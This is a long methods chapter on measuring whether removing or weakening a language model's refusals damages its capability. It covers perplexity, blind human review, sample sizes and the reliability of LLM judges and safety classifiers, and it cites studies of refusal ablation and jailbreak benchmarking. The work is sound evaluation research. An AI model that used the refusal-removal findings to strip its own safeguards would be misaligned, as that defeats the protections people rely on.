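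Perplexity on fixed text can miss a loss of reasoning ability, because a model can predict most words in ordinary prose without much reasoning. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text depend on a calculation, and the modified model gives each of them half the probability the original did. If the other tokens keep the same probabilities, perplexity rises by only about 1.4%, although the modified model may now get many of the calculations wrong.

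### Empty, cut-off and looping answers

The simplest check is to count replies that have plainly failed. In his 2026 study, Young flags replies that are empty, repetitive or made up mostly of unprintable characters, and separately records whether each reply was cut off at the 512-token limit.

A program can detect loops by measuring how varied the wording is. One measure, distinct-3, is the number of different three-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains seven three-word sequences but only three different ones, so it scores 0.43. Ordinary prose usually scores close to 1.

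Cut-off answers need more care, because a good explanation may be longer than the length limit. If 10% of the original model's answers and 12% of the modified model's reach the limit, the modified model may only be wordier. If the increase is much larger, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b, someone needs to read the answers.

These counts detect little besides collapse. A model that confidently names the wrong composer passes all of them. So does one that answers every question with a single letter, unless the evaluator also sets a minimum length.

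### Filtering by fluency before scoring

Evaluators can use perplexity to filter out garbled text that would distort another score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether protecting certain layers of a model preserves its refusals during harmful fine-tuning. A badly damaged model might produce a fragment such as "I cannot" in the middle of nonsense, and a program that searches for stock refusal phrases would count it as a refusal. The team therefore counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of these phrases and had a perplexity below 50 under the original model.

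The team points out that a model that repeats "I cannot" endlessly passes this rule, because its output contains a refusal phrase and is highly predictable. A stricter version of the rule also requires a distinct-3 score of at least 0.70. Of the 28,417 replies that passed the first filter, 1,273 (about 4.5%) failed the stricter one, and most of these came from a single control condition. In the main comparisons, the refusal rate differed by no more than 0.03 whether the team used the phrases alone, the perplexity filter or the stricter rule, so garbled text did not produce their results.

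The filter applied only to refusals, but the team also used the same checks on another group of replies. After fine-tuning with some layers protected, 535 of 1,800 replies contained no set refusal phrase, yet an automated safety classifier rated them safe. Gibberish would have explained the rating, but only one of the 535 failed the coherence checks, and their median perplexity was 3.3. The team had to read the replies to learn that they didn't help the user. The models typically restated the request and commented on it, often with a warning.

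When testing capability, the evaluator must also decide how to score the answers the filter removes. Suppose the original model gets 90 of 100 questions right. The modified model writes 10 garbled answers and gets 81 of the other 90 right. If the evaluator discards the garbled answers, both models score 90%, which hides the loss. Counting them as wrong gives the modified model 81%, which is what a user would experience. If the evaluator also reports the number of garbled answers, readers can see how much of the loss comes from collapse.

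The choice of reference model can also bias a filter. The original model usually refuses hazardous requests, so it may assign a low probability to the opening of a well-written answer simply because it is not a refusal. Using a third model as the reference would reduce this problem.

### A first alarm

The main advantage of these measures is that they need few resources. To compute first-token divergence on 100 prompts, each model processes each prompt only once and doesn't write an answer. Perplexity and collapse counts need written text, but no answer key or judge. An evaluator can run all of these measures on every version of a model and save more demanding tests for the versions that pass.

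These measures can also respond to changes too small to alter a benchmark score. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* argues that accuracy is "often a blunt instrument" that hides gradual damage until a model collapses, and proposes perplexity as a finer measure. This is plausible when probabilities shift but the top answer stays the same. However, the paper also uses perplexity to show how well its own editing method preserves capability, so its recommendation is not independent. Perplexity can also be less sensitive than accuracy when the damage affects only the few tokens that depend on reasoning.

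A sudden rise in divergence or a batch of looping answers is a good reason to stop and investigate, though the cause is sometimes a faulty chat template rather than the modification. A low reading is only a reason to move on to the next test. The values for individual prompts are often more useful than the average, because an evaluator can sort the prompts by how far the answers have shifted and read the most changed answers first.

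## How to run a blind review of open-ended answers

Automatic measures can show that a modified model's answers have changed, but someone has to read the answers to decide whether they are worse. In a blind review, reviewers don't know which model wrote which answer. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects damage will tend to find it, and one who made the modification may overlook it.

### Prompts and answers

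Evaluators should use harmless prompts that both models answer. If only the original refuses, the reviewer can tell the models apart, and the comparison measures willingness instead of ability. Models may refuse even harmless prompts. In *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024), four models refused between 0% and 12% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Refusals are rarer on ordinary questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, the highest overall refusal rate was 0.44%, although that model refused 2% of the questions in Zulu.

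The evaluator should run every candidate prompt through both models, drop those that either model refuses, and report how many were dropped. Prompts that produce gibberish have to stay in, because discarding failed answers hides capability loss.

Some of the prompts should be hard, because two models may answer an easy one almost identically. Both models answer under the same decoding settings. The evaluator decides in advance how many answers to take for each prompt and keeps all of them, since picking the best of several would hide failures. Like a benchmark, a review that uses only harmless prompts can't detect a loss confined to subjects the original model refuses to discuss.

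### Concealing the source

Whoever prepares the answers should remove model names and other metadata and give each answer a random code. Someone who doesn't review answers should keep the list that links codes to models. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which compares a targeted ablation with a random one, an outside annotator worked from a form that omitted the condition name and the result of an automatic pre-filter. This is safer than giving annotators the full file and telling them not to look at that information.

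Removing model names from the answers may not be enough to make a review blind. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated answers from ten models without seeing which model had written each one. But each participant had put all 62 questions to all ten models and saved the 620 replies, so they may have recognized some. It is better if the people who judge the answers did not collect them.

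When two answers appear side by side, reviewers may favour one side. If the original model's answer were always on the left, and a reviewer with no real preference chose the left answer 60% of the time, the original would seem to win 60:40. Putting each model on the left in a random half of the pairs cancels this bias. The pairs should also come in random order, so that tired reviewers don't judge one subject more carelessly than the others.

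### Rules to fix in advance

Reviewers need a rubric that defines what makes one answer better than another. It might rank factual errors first, missing content second and clarity third, and exclude friendliness. Practice helps reviewers apply the rubric consistently. The participants in *Response drift* began with five practice questions, which came with example answers at every level of the five-point scale and did not count towards the results.

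The evaluator should also decide beforehand which judgements to exclude. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports 304 comparisons of machine-written text by nine raters, and the removal of four flagged entries. Even one exclusion can change whether a close result is significant. If reviewers prefer the original model 111 times and the modified model 83 times, McNemar's statistic is 4.04, just above the 3.84 needed for significance. Excluding one preference for the original lowers it to 3.78.

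If reviewers compare the models on five independent qualities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, at least one test will give a false alarm about 23% of the time. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can name one main outcome in advance or correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those an evaluator might be tempted to leave out.

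### Hidden controls

The evaluator can test the reviewers by mixing unlabelled controls in with the real pairs and analysing the controls separately. One such control is a hidden repeat, a pair that the reviewer has already judged, shown again with the sides swapped. Reviewers who often choose a different answer the second time add noise, which pulls the result towards 50:50 and can hide a capability loss.

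In a same-model pair, the original model wrote both answers. People often state a preference even when neither option is better. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a study of consumer tests, most consumers reported a preference between supposedly identical samples. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues developed statistical tests for comparing real pairs with such placebo pairs.

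A blind review of written answers should include control pairs, each made of two answers sampled separately from the same model for the same prompt, because readers would easily spot a pair of identical texts. Suppose reviewers state a preference in 70 of 100 control pairs and in 90 of 100 pairs that compare the original model with the modified one, and those 90 preferences split 45 to 45. The even split gives no evidence of a net loss. But reviewers stated a preference more often than ordinary variation between samples would explain, which suggests that the modification improved some answers and worsened others. The choices in control pairs also reveal any bias towards answers shown on one side.

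In a planted-error control, the evaluator inserts a mistake into a good answer, such as a wrong date or a swapped cause and effect. If reviewers find 18 of 30 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. At that rate, a rise from 10 real errors per 100 answers to 20 would show up as a rise from 6 to 12. The planted errors should be about as subtle as real ones, because errors that are easier to spot would make the detection rate too high. Reviewers should also see unaltered answers that an expert has checked, because a reviewer who marks everything as wrong would find every planted error.

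Both kinds of control have been used before in model testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that Kaplan developed to measure how making a model run more efficiently affects its output. Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, where there was no effect, and included cases with a known effect that the method should detect.

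### Ties and undecidable pairs

Reviewers should be able to record a tie when two answers are equally good, and a separate "can't decide" when they can't judge, perhaps because they don't know the subject. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues used a similar option when three reviewers labelled each answer safe, unsafe or uncertain. The option is just as useful for judging quality. A subject expert can review the undecided pairs, whereas counting them as ties would mistake a reviewer's lack of knowledge for evidence that the models are equal.

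The results should include the number of ties. Suppose reviewers prefer the original model in 60% of untied pairs. If 10% of all pairs are ties, the original wins 54 pairs in every 100 and loses 36. If 80% are ties, it wins only 12 and loses 8. The preference is 60:40 in both cases, but in the second most users would rarely notice a difference.

### Scores, preferences and error counts

Reviewers can score each answer on its own, choose the better of two, or check answers for errors against a reference. Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases. The original model explains clearly that we see different amounts of the Moon's sunlit half as it orbits the Earth, and the modified model gives the same explanation in a muddled order. A reviewer who compares the two answers will probably choose the original model's, one who scores them separately might give both 4 out of 5, and one who checks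 for errors would find none in either.

A modified model might write a fluent answer that wrongly attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow. A reviewer who checks the answer against a reference will catch the mistake, but one who knows no astronomy might prefer the wrong answer to a correct one. Checking for errors is therefore the best test for lost or distorted knowledge, while asking reviewers which of two answers they prefer is better at detecting small declines in clarity, organization and completeness.

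Absolute scores measure the quality of answers most directly. A model that loses a head-to-head comparison 60:40 could be writing excellent answers or terrible ones. Food researchers face the same limit with preference tests, and *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends rating scales when the size of a preference matters. However, a small decline in quality may not move an answer from one point on the scale to the next.

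In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained language models to recognize text from compressed versions of themselves, and found that the models did much better when they could compare texts than when they saw only one. When a model saw one text and had to say which of three versions wrote it, training raised accuracy from 33% (chance) to only about 38%. When it saw texts from all three versions and had to find a particular one, accuracy rose from 33% to about 60%. When it had to choose between two texts, accuracy rose from 50% to about 61%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the final results are 0.07, 0.40 and 0.22. This is only indirect evidence about people judging the quality of a text, because the judges were language models identifying its source.

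A reference answer can't list every correct claim, so reviewers marking errors have to look up any claims it doesn't cover. The evaluator should report errors per claim as well as per answer, to account for differences in length. If there is time, reviewers can choose the better answer before marking errors, which shows whether their preference reflects accuracy or presentation.

### How many pairs to judge

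The number of pairs depends on how small a preference the evaluator wants to detect. If p is the true share of untied pairs in which reviewers prefer the original, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For p = 0.6, the review needs 194 untied pairs. The table gives the numbers for other preferences and for 90% power, where 1.28 replaces 0.84.

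| True preference for the original | Untied pairs, 80% power | Untied pairs, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 259 |
| 65:35 | 85 | 113 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 62 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives almost the same figure, about 114, for a 65:35 preference at 90% power. For absolute scores, it gives about 119 paired observations to detect an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is 0.3 points on a five-point scale if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 point.

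Ties increase the number of pairs an evaluator needs. If 35% of pairs are ties, it takes 299 pairs to obtain 194 preferences. Each participant in *Response drift* spent about 60 hours on 620 answers, or nearly six minutes per answer. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 58 hours to read the 598 answers in 299 pairs, not counting any controls.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgements to estimate the preference, then calculating the required sample from that estimate. In one example, a 56% preference in a pilot of 50 judgements implies that the full study needs about 731. But the 95% confidence interval for that preference is roughly 42% to 70%, so the calculated sample could be far too small or far too large. It is safer to calculate the sample from the smallest preference that would matter. A pilot is still useful for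 estimating the tie rate and finding faults in the rubric.

As Lee warns, an inconclusive result doesn't show that two models are equal, so a claim of no meaningful loss needs a non-inferiority test, as it does on a benchmark. Suppose 194 preferences split evenly between the original and modified models. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the share preferring the original is about 56%, so the modified model would pass with a margin of 60% but fail with a margin of 55%. With the 55% margin, the evaluator would need about 619 untied pairs to have an 80% chance of a pass if the models are truly equal. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* gives a rough rule for tasting panels, that showing similarity takes twice as many assessors as showing a difference, but calculating the number from the chosen margin is more reliable.

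### Several judgements of one prompt

The calculation holds only if the 194 pairs come from different prompts. If five reviewers judge the same 40 pairs, they produce 200 judgements, but these cover only 40 pairs. When the modified model makes an obvious mistake in one pair, all five reviewers will probably prefer the original model's answer. Their agreement is good evidence about that pair, but little evidence of how often the modified model makes such mistakes on other prompts.

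A standard correction for correlation between judgements of the same prompt divides the total number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgements per prompt and r is the correlation between them. With five judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 200 judgements carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. If the reviewers always agreed, the 200 judgements would carry only as much information as 40 independent ones.

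Several answers from one model to the same prompt are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question once is likely to misunderstand it again. Miller found that standard errors on two popular benchmarks could be more than three times as large once he accounted for related questions. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one ninth as many independent observations.

Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole prompts. A program randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, and keeps all the judgements attached to each one. It then recalculates the preference and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval that reflects the number of prompts.

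With a budget of 200 judgements, collecting one judgement on each of 200 prompts usually compares the models more precisely than collecting five on each of 40. Some pairs of answers still need several reviewers to show whether reviewers agree. If one person reviews everything, even a large sample measures only that person's preferences.

### Clues to which model wrote an answer

Changes in tone can reveal which model wrote an answer. If one answer to a question about headaches ends with advice to see a doctor and the other doesn't, a reviewer who knows the study's purpose can guess which model wrote each. Reviewers who are familiar with the models spot such clues more easily. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the only human evaluator of 60 blind pairs was one of the paper's authors, who may have recognized the styles under study.

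It is usually better to leave the answers intact, recruit reviewers who don't know what kind of modification is being tested, and tell them to ignore warnings unless the user really needs them. Deleting the warnings would remove a clue to which model wrote each answer, but reviewers would then be judging text that no model wrote. After the review, the evaluator can check whether the reviewers' preference also holds in pairs where neither answer contains a warning.

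To check the blinding, the evaluator can ask reviewers at the end of the study to guess which model wrote each answer. If they have only two choices and no useful clues, they will get at least 61 of 100 guesses right less than 2% of the time. The evaluator should also ask for their reasons, because a high score may not mean that the blinding failed. Reviewers who assume that the modified model wrote the worse answers will guess well if it is worse.

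Length can mislead reviewers even when they don't know which model wrote an answer. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a validation in which a comparison method matched experts' preferences on 88% of pairs, a rubric on 75%, and choosing the longer answer on 72%.

Suppose the modified model writes the longer answer in 150 of 200 pairs, and reviewers choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The modified model will win 90 of those 150 pairs and 20 of the other 50. It leads 110 to 90 although it is no better than the original, and the same bias could hide a real loss of capability.

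To check for the effect of length, the evaluator can report results separately for pairs where the original model's answer is shorter and pairs where it is longer. In the example, the original wins 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. Weighting the two groups equally gives an even split, so the apparent improvement disappears. This adjustment can go too far, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as including a necessary step. Marking errors and missing content helps separate useful detail from padding. Cutting all the answers to the same length would be worse. The raters in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* saw only the first 35 words of each text, which is enough to judge fluency but not to catch an error in the second paragraph of an explanation.

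### What human reviewers have found

The best-known human comparison used compressed models, so it is only indirect evidence about removing refusals. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compared a 103-billion-parameter model with compressed versions of it. Fluent speakers of five languages saw the original model's answer and a compressed model's answer in shuffled order, scored both on a five-point scale and stated a preference. They judged two sets of 150 prompts in each language.

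The abstract contrasts a 1.7% average drop on automatic tests in Japanese with a 16.0% drop reported by human evaluators, but the two percentages measure different things. The first is a relative fall in test scores, such as from 60 to 59. The second is the relative fall from an even 50% win rate to the compressed model's 42.0%. The figures don't show that people saw ten times as much damage, because if nearly every answer became very slightly worse, the win rate might fall sharply while test scores hardly moved.

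The Japanese result is also imprecise. With 150 prompts, the standard error can be as high as 4 points, which puts an even split at the edge of the 95% confidence interval. The average over the four non-English languages is stronger evidence of a loss. The compressed model won 44.8% of those comparisons, although the four sets were translations of the same 150 prompts, so they are not independent.

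An LLM judge gave the compressed model an average win rate of 44.0% on the same answers, close to the human figure, so the contrast with the benchmarks seems to come more from the kind of test than from the use of human judges. The choice of prompts also mattered. On the second, easier set, human judges gave the compressed model an average win rate of about 48%, and Japanese reviewers slightly preferred it to the original.

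Newer work has not settled the question. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss in languages other than English, but it used only benchmark scores and acknowledges that the less natural writing Marchisio and colleagues observed is hard to measure without native speakers. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three raters ranked answers from chatbots playing a character, and the heavily compressed models did about as well as the others. With only three raters and one narrow task, that result can't rule out a modest loss.

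We found no large human review in which multiple raters judged the quality of answers from safety-removed models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) had two people each label 200 answers from 20 original and modified models, but they recorded only whether each answer was a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues report trivia ratings from an LLM judge, and Russinovich had a single blinded expert check his judge's verdicts.

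## How far one evaluator can be trusted

A count of errors in written answers is only as reliable as the person or program judging them. Russinovich published enough detail to check one such evaluator closely. His LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, labelled answers about chemical and biological hazards as fatally flawed or not. A specialist in the field then labelled a sample of the same answers blind.

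### Agreement between a judge and an expert

The sample contained 140 different answers, balanced between those the judge had flagged and those it had cleared, plus 14 hidden repeats. The expert couldn't decide about 39 of the 140. On the other 101, the expert and the judge agreed 72.3% of the time.

Russinovich's published rates are enough to rebuild the full table. The judge flagged 49 of the 101 answers, and the expert confirmed 42 of those (85.7%). The judge cleared the other 52, and the expert found a fatal flaw in 21 of them (40.4%).

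| | Expert: fatal flaw | Expert: no fatal flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fatal flaw | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| Judge: no fatal flaw | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| Total | 63 | 38 | 101 |

Two evaluators will agree on some answers by chance. The judge flagged 48.5% of these answers and the expert 62.4%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would both have flagged 30.3% of the answers and both cleared 19.4%, for a chance agreement of 49.6%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the two evaluators achieved:

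kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.723 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496), or 0.45, which matches the published figure. With only 101 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.62.

Raw agreement can make a useless judge look reliable. If 95 of 100 answers are sound and a judge marks all 100 as sound, it agrees with an accurate expert 95% of the time, but it misses all five flawed answers and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

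Kappa also depends on the mix of answers in the sample. If the judge's verdicts were as reliable as in this audit but it flagged only 10% of a model's answers, it would agree with the expert on 62% of all the answers, and kappa would be 0.18. We therefore can't infer from a kappa of 0.45 on a balanced sample how well the judge did on a model whose answers it rarely flagged.

The 40.4% figure is the share of answers cleared by the judge that had a flaw by the expert's standard. Russinovich calls this a false-negative rate, but that term usually means the share of real flaws that a judge misses. By the expert's standard, the judge missed 21 of 63 flaws, or 33%.

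### What judge errors do to a comparison

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to give flawed answers once someone removes its refusals, and leaves another copy without this defense. If the judge flags 60% of the defended copy's answers and 30% of the undefended copy's, the measured gap is 30 percentage points.

The audit's rates can correct both figures. Of every 100 defended answers, the judge flags 60 and clears 40. By the expert's standard, about 51 of the flagged answers and 16 of the cleared ones have a fatal flaw, for a total of about 68. Of every 100 undefended answers, the judge flags 30 and clears 70, and about 26 of the flagged answers and 28 of the cleared ones have a fatal flaw, for a total of 54. The correction reduces the gap from 30 points to 14.

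The judge missed so many flaws that both totals rise, and the lower one rises more because it includes more answers the judge had cleared. Any gap shrinks to about 45% of its original size, the difference between 85.7% and 40.4%. Russinovich makes the same calculation and reports that the defence's effects roughly halve but remain positive in the models the audit covered. A gap of 71 points becomes 32 for Qwen3-14B, and a gap of 27 points becomes 12 for gpt-oss-20b.

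The correction is uncertain because it is based on 49 flagged answers and 52 cleared ones, so the corrected gap in the 60%-and-30% example could be anywhere from about 9 to 19 points.

The comparison also assumes that a verdict is equally reliable whichever copy wrote the answer. If cleared answers from the undefended copy contain more undetected flaws than those from the defended copy, the true gap is smaller still and may reverse. The table shows how the result changes with this assumption.

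| Assumption about the judge | Defended copy | Undefended copy | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Its verdicts are equally reliable for both copies | 68% | 54% | 14 |
| It leaves flaws in 20% of cleared defended answers and 55% of cleared undefended ones | 59% | 64% | −5 |
| It catches the same share of flaws in both copies | 93% | 29% | 64 |

The last row comes from a different correction, which starts from the judge's skill. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula behind it:

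judged rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The catch rate is the share of flawed answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers it flags. If the judge flags 45% of answers overall, the midpoint of 60% and 30%, the audit implies a catch rate of about 63% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. Solving the formula for the true rates of flawed answers then gives 93% and 29%. Correcting the gap with the same 101 verdicts can therefore shrink it to 14 points or widen it to 64, depending on which property of the judge stays constant between the two copies.

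Russinovich reports that the judge missed 17 of the 22 flaws the expert found in undefended answers (77%), but only 6 of the 39 in defended answers (15%). A difference that large counts against the assumption of equal skill, and so against the 64-point gap. He also takes it as a sign that the judge's verdicts aren't equally reliable for the two copies, which would undermine the 14-point figure too.

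That second inference is less secure. Even if the judge's verdicts were equally reliable for both copies, it would miss a larger share of the undefended copy's flaws because it clears more of that copy's answers. In the 60%-and-30% example, it would miss 24% of the flaws in the defended copy and 52% in the undefended one. The reported difference is larger, but it is based on few answers.

The split by model also doesn't match the table's totals. It has 23 misses among 61 flaws, while the table has 21 among 63. Russinovich does not explain the mismatch. The split may come from a separate comparison in which the expert judged paired answers from both copies of Qwen3-14B. The expert found a fatal flaw only in the defended copy's answer in 22 pairs, and only in the undefended copy's in 6. The defended answers therefore had 16 more flaws than the undefended ones, close to the difference of 17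 in the split.

This paired comparison needs no correction, since it uses the expert's verdicts directly. The result of 22 against 6 has a p-value of 0.004. When Russinovich kept only the answers the expert was seeing for the first time, the p-value rose to 0.28. The expert's verdicts are evidence of a real effect on this model, though weaker evidence than the first p-value suggests, and they give little information about its exact size.

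A judge's false alarms can also add up when an evaluator samples many answers to each prompt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if its errors were independent, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag at least one of 50 sound answers about 39.5% of the time. An evaluator who reports the share of prompts with any flawed answer needs to check how well the judge classifies prompts from their full sets of answers.

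### The limits of the expert

All of these corrections assume the expert is right. The hidden repeats are only a weak test of whether the expert is consistent. Of the 14 repeats, only 8 had a definite verdict both times, and the expert gave the same verdict in all 8. If the expert changed 31% of verdicts on a second look, eight matches in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. To rule out with the same confidence that an evaluator changes more than 5% of verdicts, we would need 59 matching repeats and no mismatches.

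A consistent expert may still be wrong. Someone who believes a harmless variation in a laboratory method will ruin the result will mark it as a fatal flaw every time. Having the same expert grade the answer again can't reveal that mistake, but a second expert or an experiment could.

The 39 undecided answers raise a different problem, because dropping them probably removed many of the hardest cases. If the expert had been able to decide all 140, agreement with the judge could have been anywhere from 52% to 80%. If the sample was split evenly, with 70 flagged and 70 cleared answers, the correction could shrink a gap to anywhere from 4% to 60% of its size. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but they show how much the result depends on the undecided answers.

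The expert was stricter than the original judge, GPT-4.1, and so was a newer model. Russinovich had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge 220 answers by the same rubric, of which 167 remained after he excluded repeats and answers blocked by a content filter. His figures imply that GPT-5.5 confirmed 78 of GPT-4.1's 85 fatal verdicts and found fatal flaws in 42 of the 82 answers GPT-4.1 had cleared. The kappa for agreement between the two models was 0.41. These results support the view that GPT-4.1 was lenient, although both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes about what makes an answer fail.

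A human check can overturn an automated result. In one part of the study, an LLM judge accepted reference answers as good enough to use as a standard, but a blinded human reviewer rated only 29% of one set and 38% of another as fully usable, below the required 50%. Russinovich then downgraded the findings that depended on those sets to exploratory.

### Biases in language-model judges

An LLM judge can favour the answer it reads first, just as a human reviewer can favour one side. Randomising the order cancels this bias on average. An LLM judge can also compare every pair in both orders, which is harder with people because they remember what they have read. A verdict that changes with the order can then count as a tie. Using both orders doubles the number of judgements and does not correct a preference for longer answers.

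Dang and Ngo had Qwen3-8B compare answers in both orders to check whether those that changed after an edit had also become worse. They tested three forms of edit on each of eight models, four of which are related to Qwen3-8B. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the judge's net preference for either version was within 10 points. In the other, it marked 28% of the edited model's answers as worse and 4.5% as better.

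A judge from the same family as the models being tested may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Part of this bias will cancel when the original and modified models are compared, because both belong to that family. But if the modification has changed the model's style, a judge whose style is close to the original's may score the original higher for reasons unrelated to quality. A judge from another family avoids that particular risk.

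Nguyen and colleagues tested how flaws and changes in presentation affect judges' ratings. They took answers and altered versions of them from Ye and colleagues (2024). Three small models, instructed to prioritize correctness, rated both versions from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change in rating.

| Change to the answer | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors inserted | −1.12 | −2.00 | −4.53 |
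| Longer, with no new information | +0.18 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Fearful tone | −0.44 | −0.86 | −1.95 |
| Reference to a book added | +0.09 | −0.26 | −1.47 |
| Quotation added | −0.10 | −0.21 | −2.31 |

All three judges marked down the answers with reasoning errors, but by very different amounts. Llama 2 still gave them an average of 6.76, although its instructions described 5 to 6 as medium quality and reserved 1 to 2 for answers with substantial factual errors, irrelevance or harmful content. Qwen3 penalized errors most, but it also took off more than 2 points for an added quotation.

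These differences could change the outcome of a test for capability loss. Suppose a modification puts a reasoning error of this kind into 20% of a model's answers and makes all its answers longer. If the effects add, the average rating given by Llama 2 would fall by 0.22 points for the errors and rise by 0.18 for the length, a net drop of only 0.04. The average rating given by Qwen3 would fall by about 1.2 points. An evaluator using only Llama 2 as a judge would probably report no loss.

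An invented source makes an answer less trustworthy, so a lower score may be right rather than biased. The averages also don't show how often a judge detected an error, since a few severe penalties and many mild ones can give the same average. According to the instructions, the judge receives a high-quality reference answer, but the printed prompt has no place for one, so the judges may have had to find the errors without it. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests. All three judges are small models, and two date from 2023, so the results don't describe current large models.

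Judges can also disagree almost completely about incoherent text. Dang and Ngo had two standard safety classifiers label the same 240 outputs from an edited Gemma model, half of them fluent and half collapsed into repetition. The classifiers agreed on the fluent outputs, but on the 120 collapsed ones, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% harmful and Llama Guard labeled 98.3% harmful. Averaging the two rates would give 50%, which matches neither classifier's result and isn't a useful description of the text.

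The disagreement was large enough to create a false finding. Llama Guard rated one edit's answers harmful 46 percentage points more often than another's. When Dang and Ngo stopped counting collapsed outputs as successes, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, no longer a significant difference. Llama Guard similarly misclassified the output of the models that replied in single letters. Researchers should test a judge on the kinds of damaged text a modification might produce, because good performance on fluent answers doesn't carry over.

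The same judge may even give different answers to identical requests. When Russinovich repeated requests to his judge in another part of the study, 10.6% of the borderline labels changed. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't help with a kind of error that the judge consistently misses.

### Shared errors in a panel

Adding judges would work well if they made independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine large models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided, for example, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

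On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the main set.

The panel fell short because the judges often made mistakes on the same pairs. Kohli uses that overlap to calculate the effective number of independent judges, with the same correction that applies to several reviewers judging one prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone are equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

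All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs but were wrong on 29 of them (9%), so unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them by other standard methods, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. Judging a long explanation is a different task, but Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the models chose the better of two answers, a task closer to blind review.

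*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and shows that treating every vote as independent can turn a doubtful result into a significant one. In one example, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Counting the 1,000 votes as independent gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed for significance, while counting only the 100 pairs as independent gave 1.52. In 28% of the panels, the result was significant only when the votes were counted as independent.

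Choosing judges from different families doesn't reliably solve the problem. The same study predicted that judges from one family would share more errors than judges from different families. The correlation between same-family judges' errors was 0.19 higher on one set of answers, as predicted, but 0.08 lower on another. Judges from different developers may learn from much the same text, so they can still make the same mistakes.

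### What better evidence costs

Having several experts grade the same answers separately shows how often experts agree with each other, which a single expert can't show. If two experts agree on only 75% of answers, a judge that agrees with one of them 72% of the time is nearly as good as a second expert. If they agree on 95%, the same judge is much worse than a second expert. The audit had only one expert, so we can't tell which case applies.

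If three people were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. Specialists with the same training will share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Three people reading 140 answers would make 420 judgements, which would take 42 hours at six minutes each, about the pace of the participants in *Response drift*.

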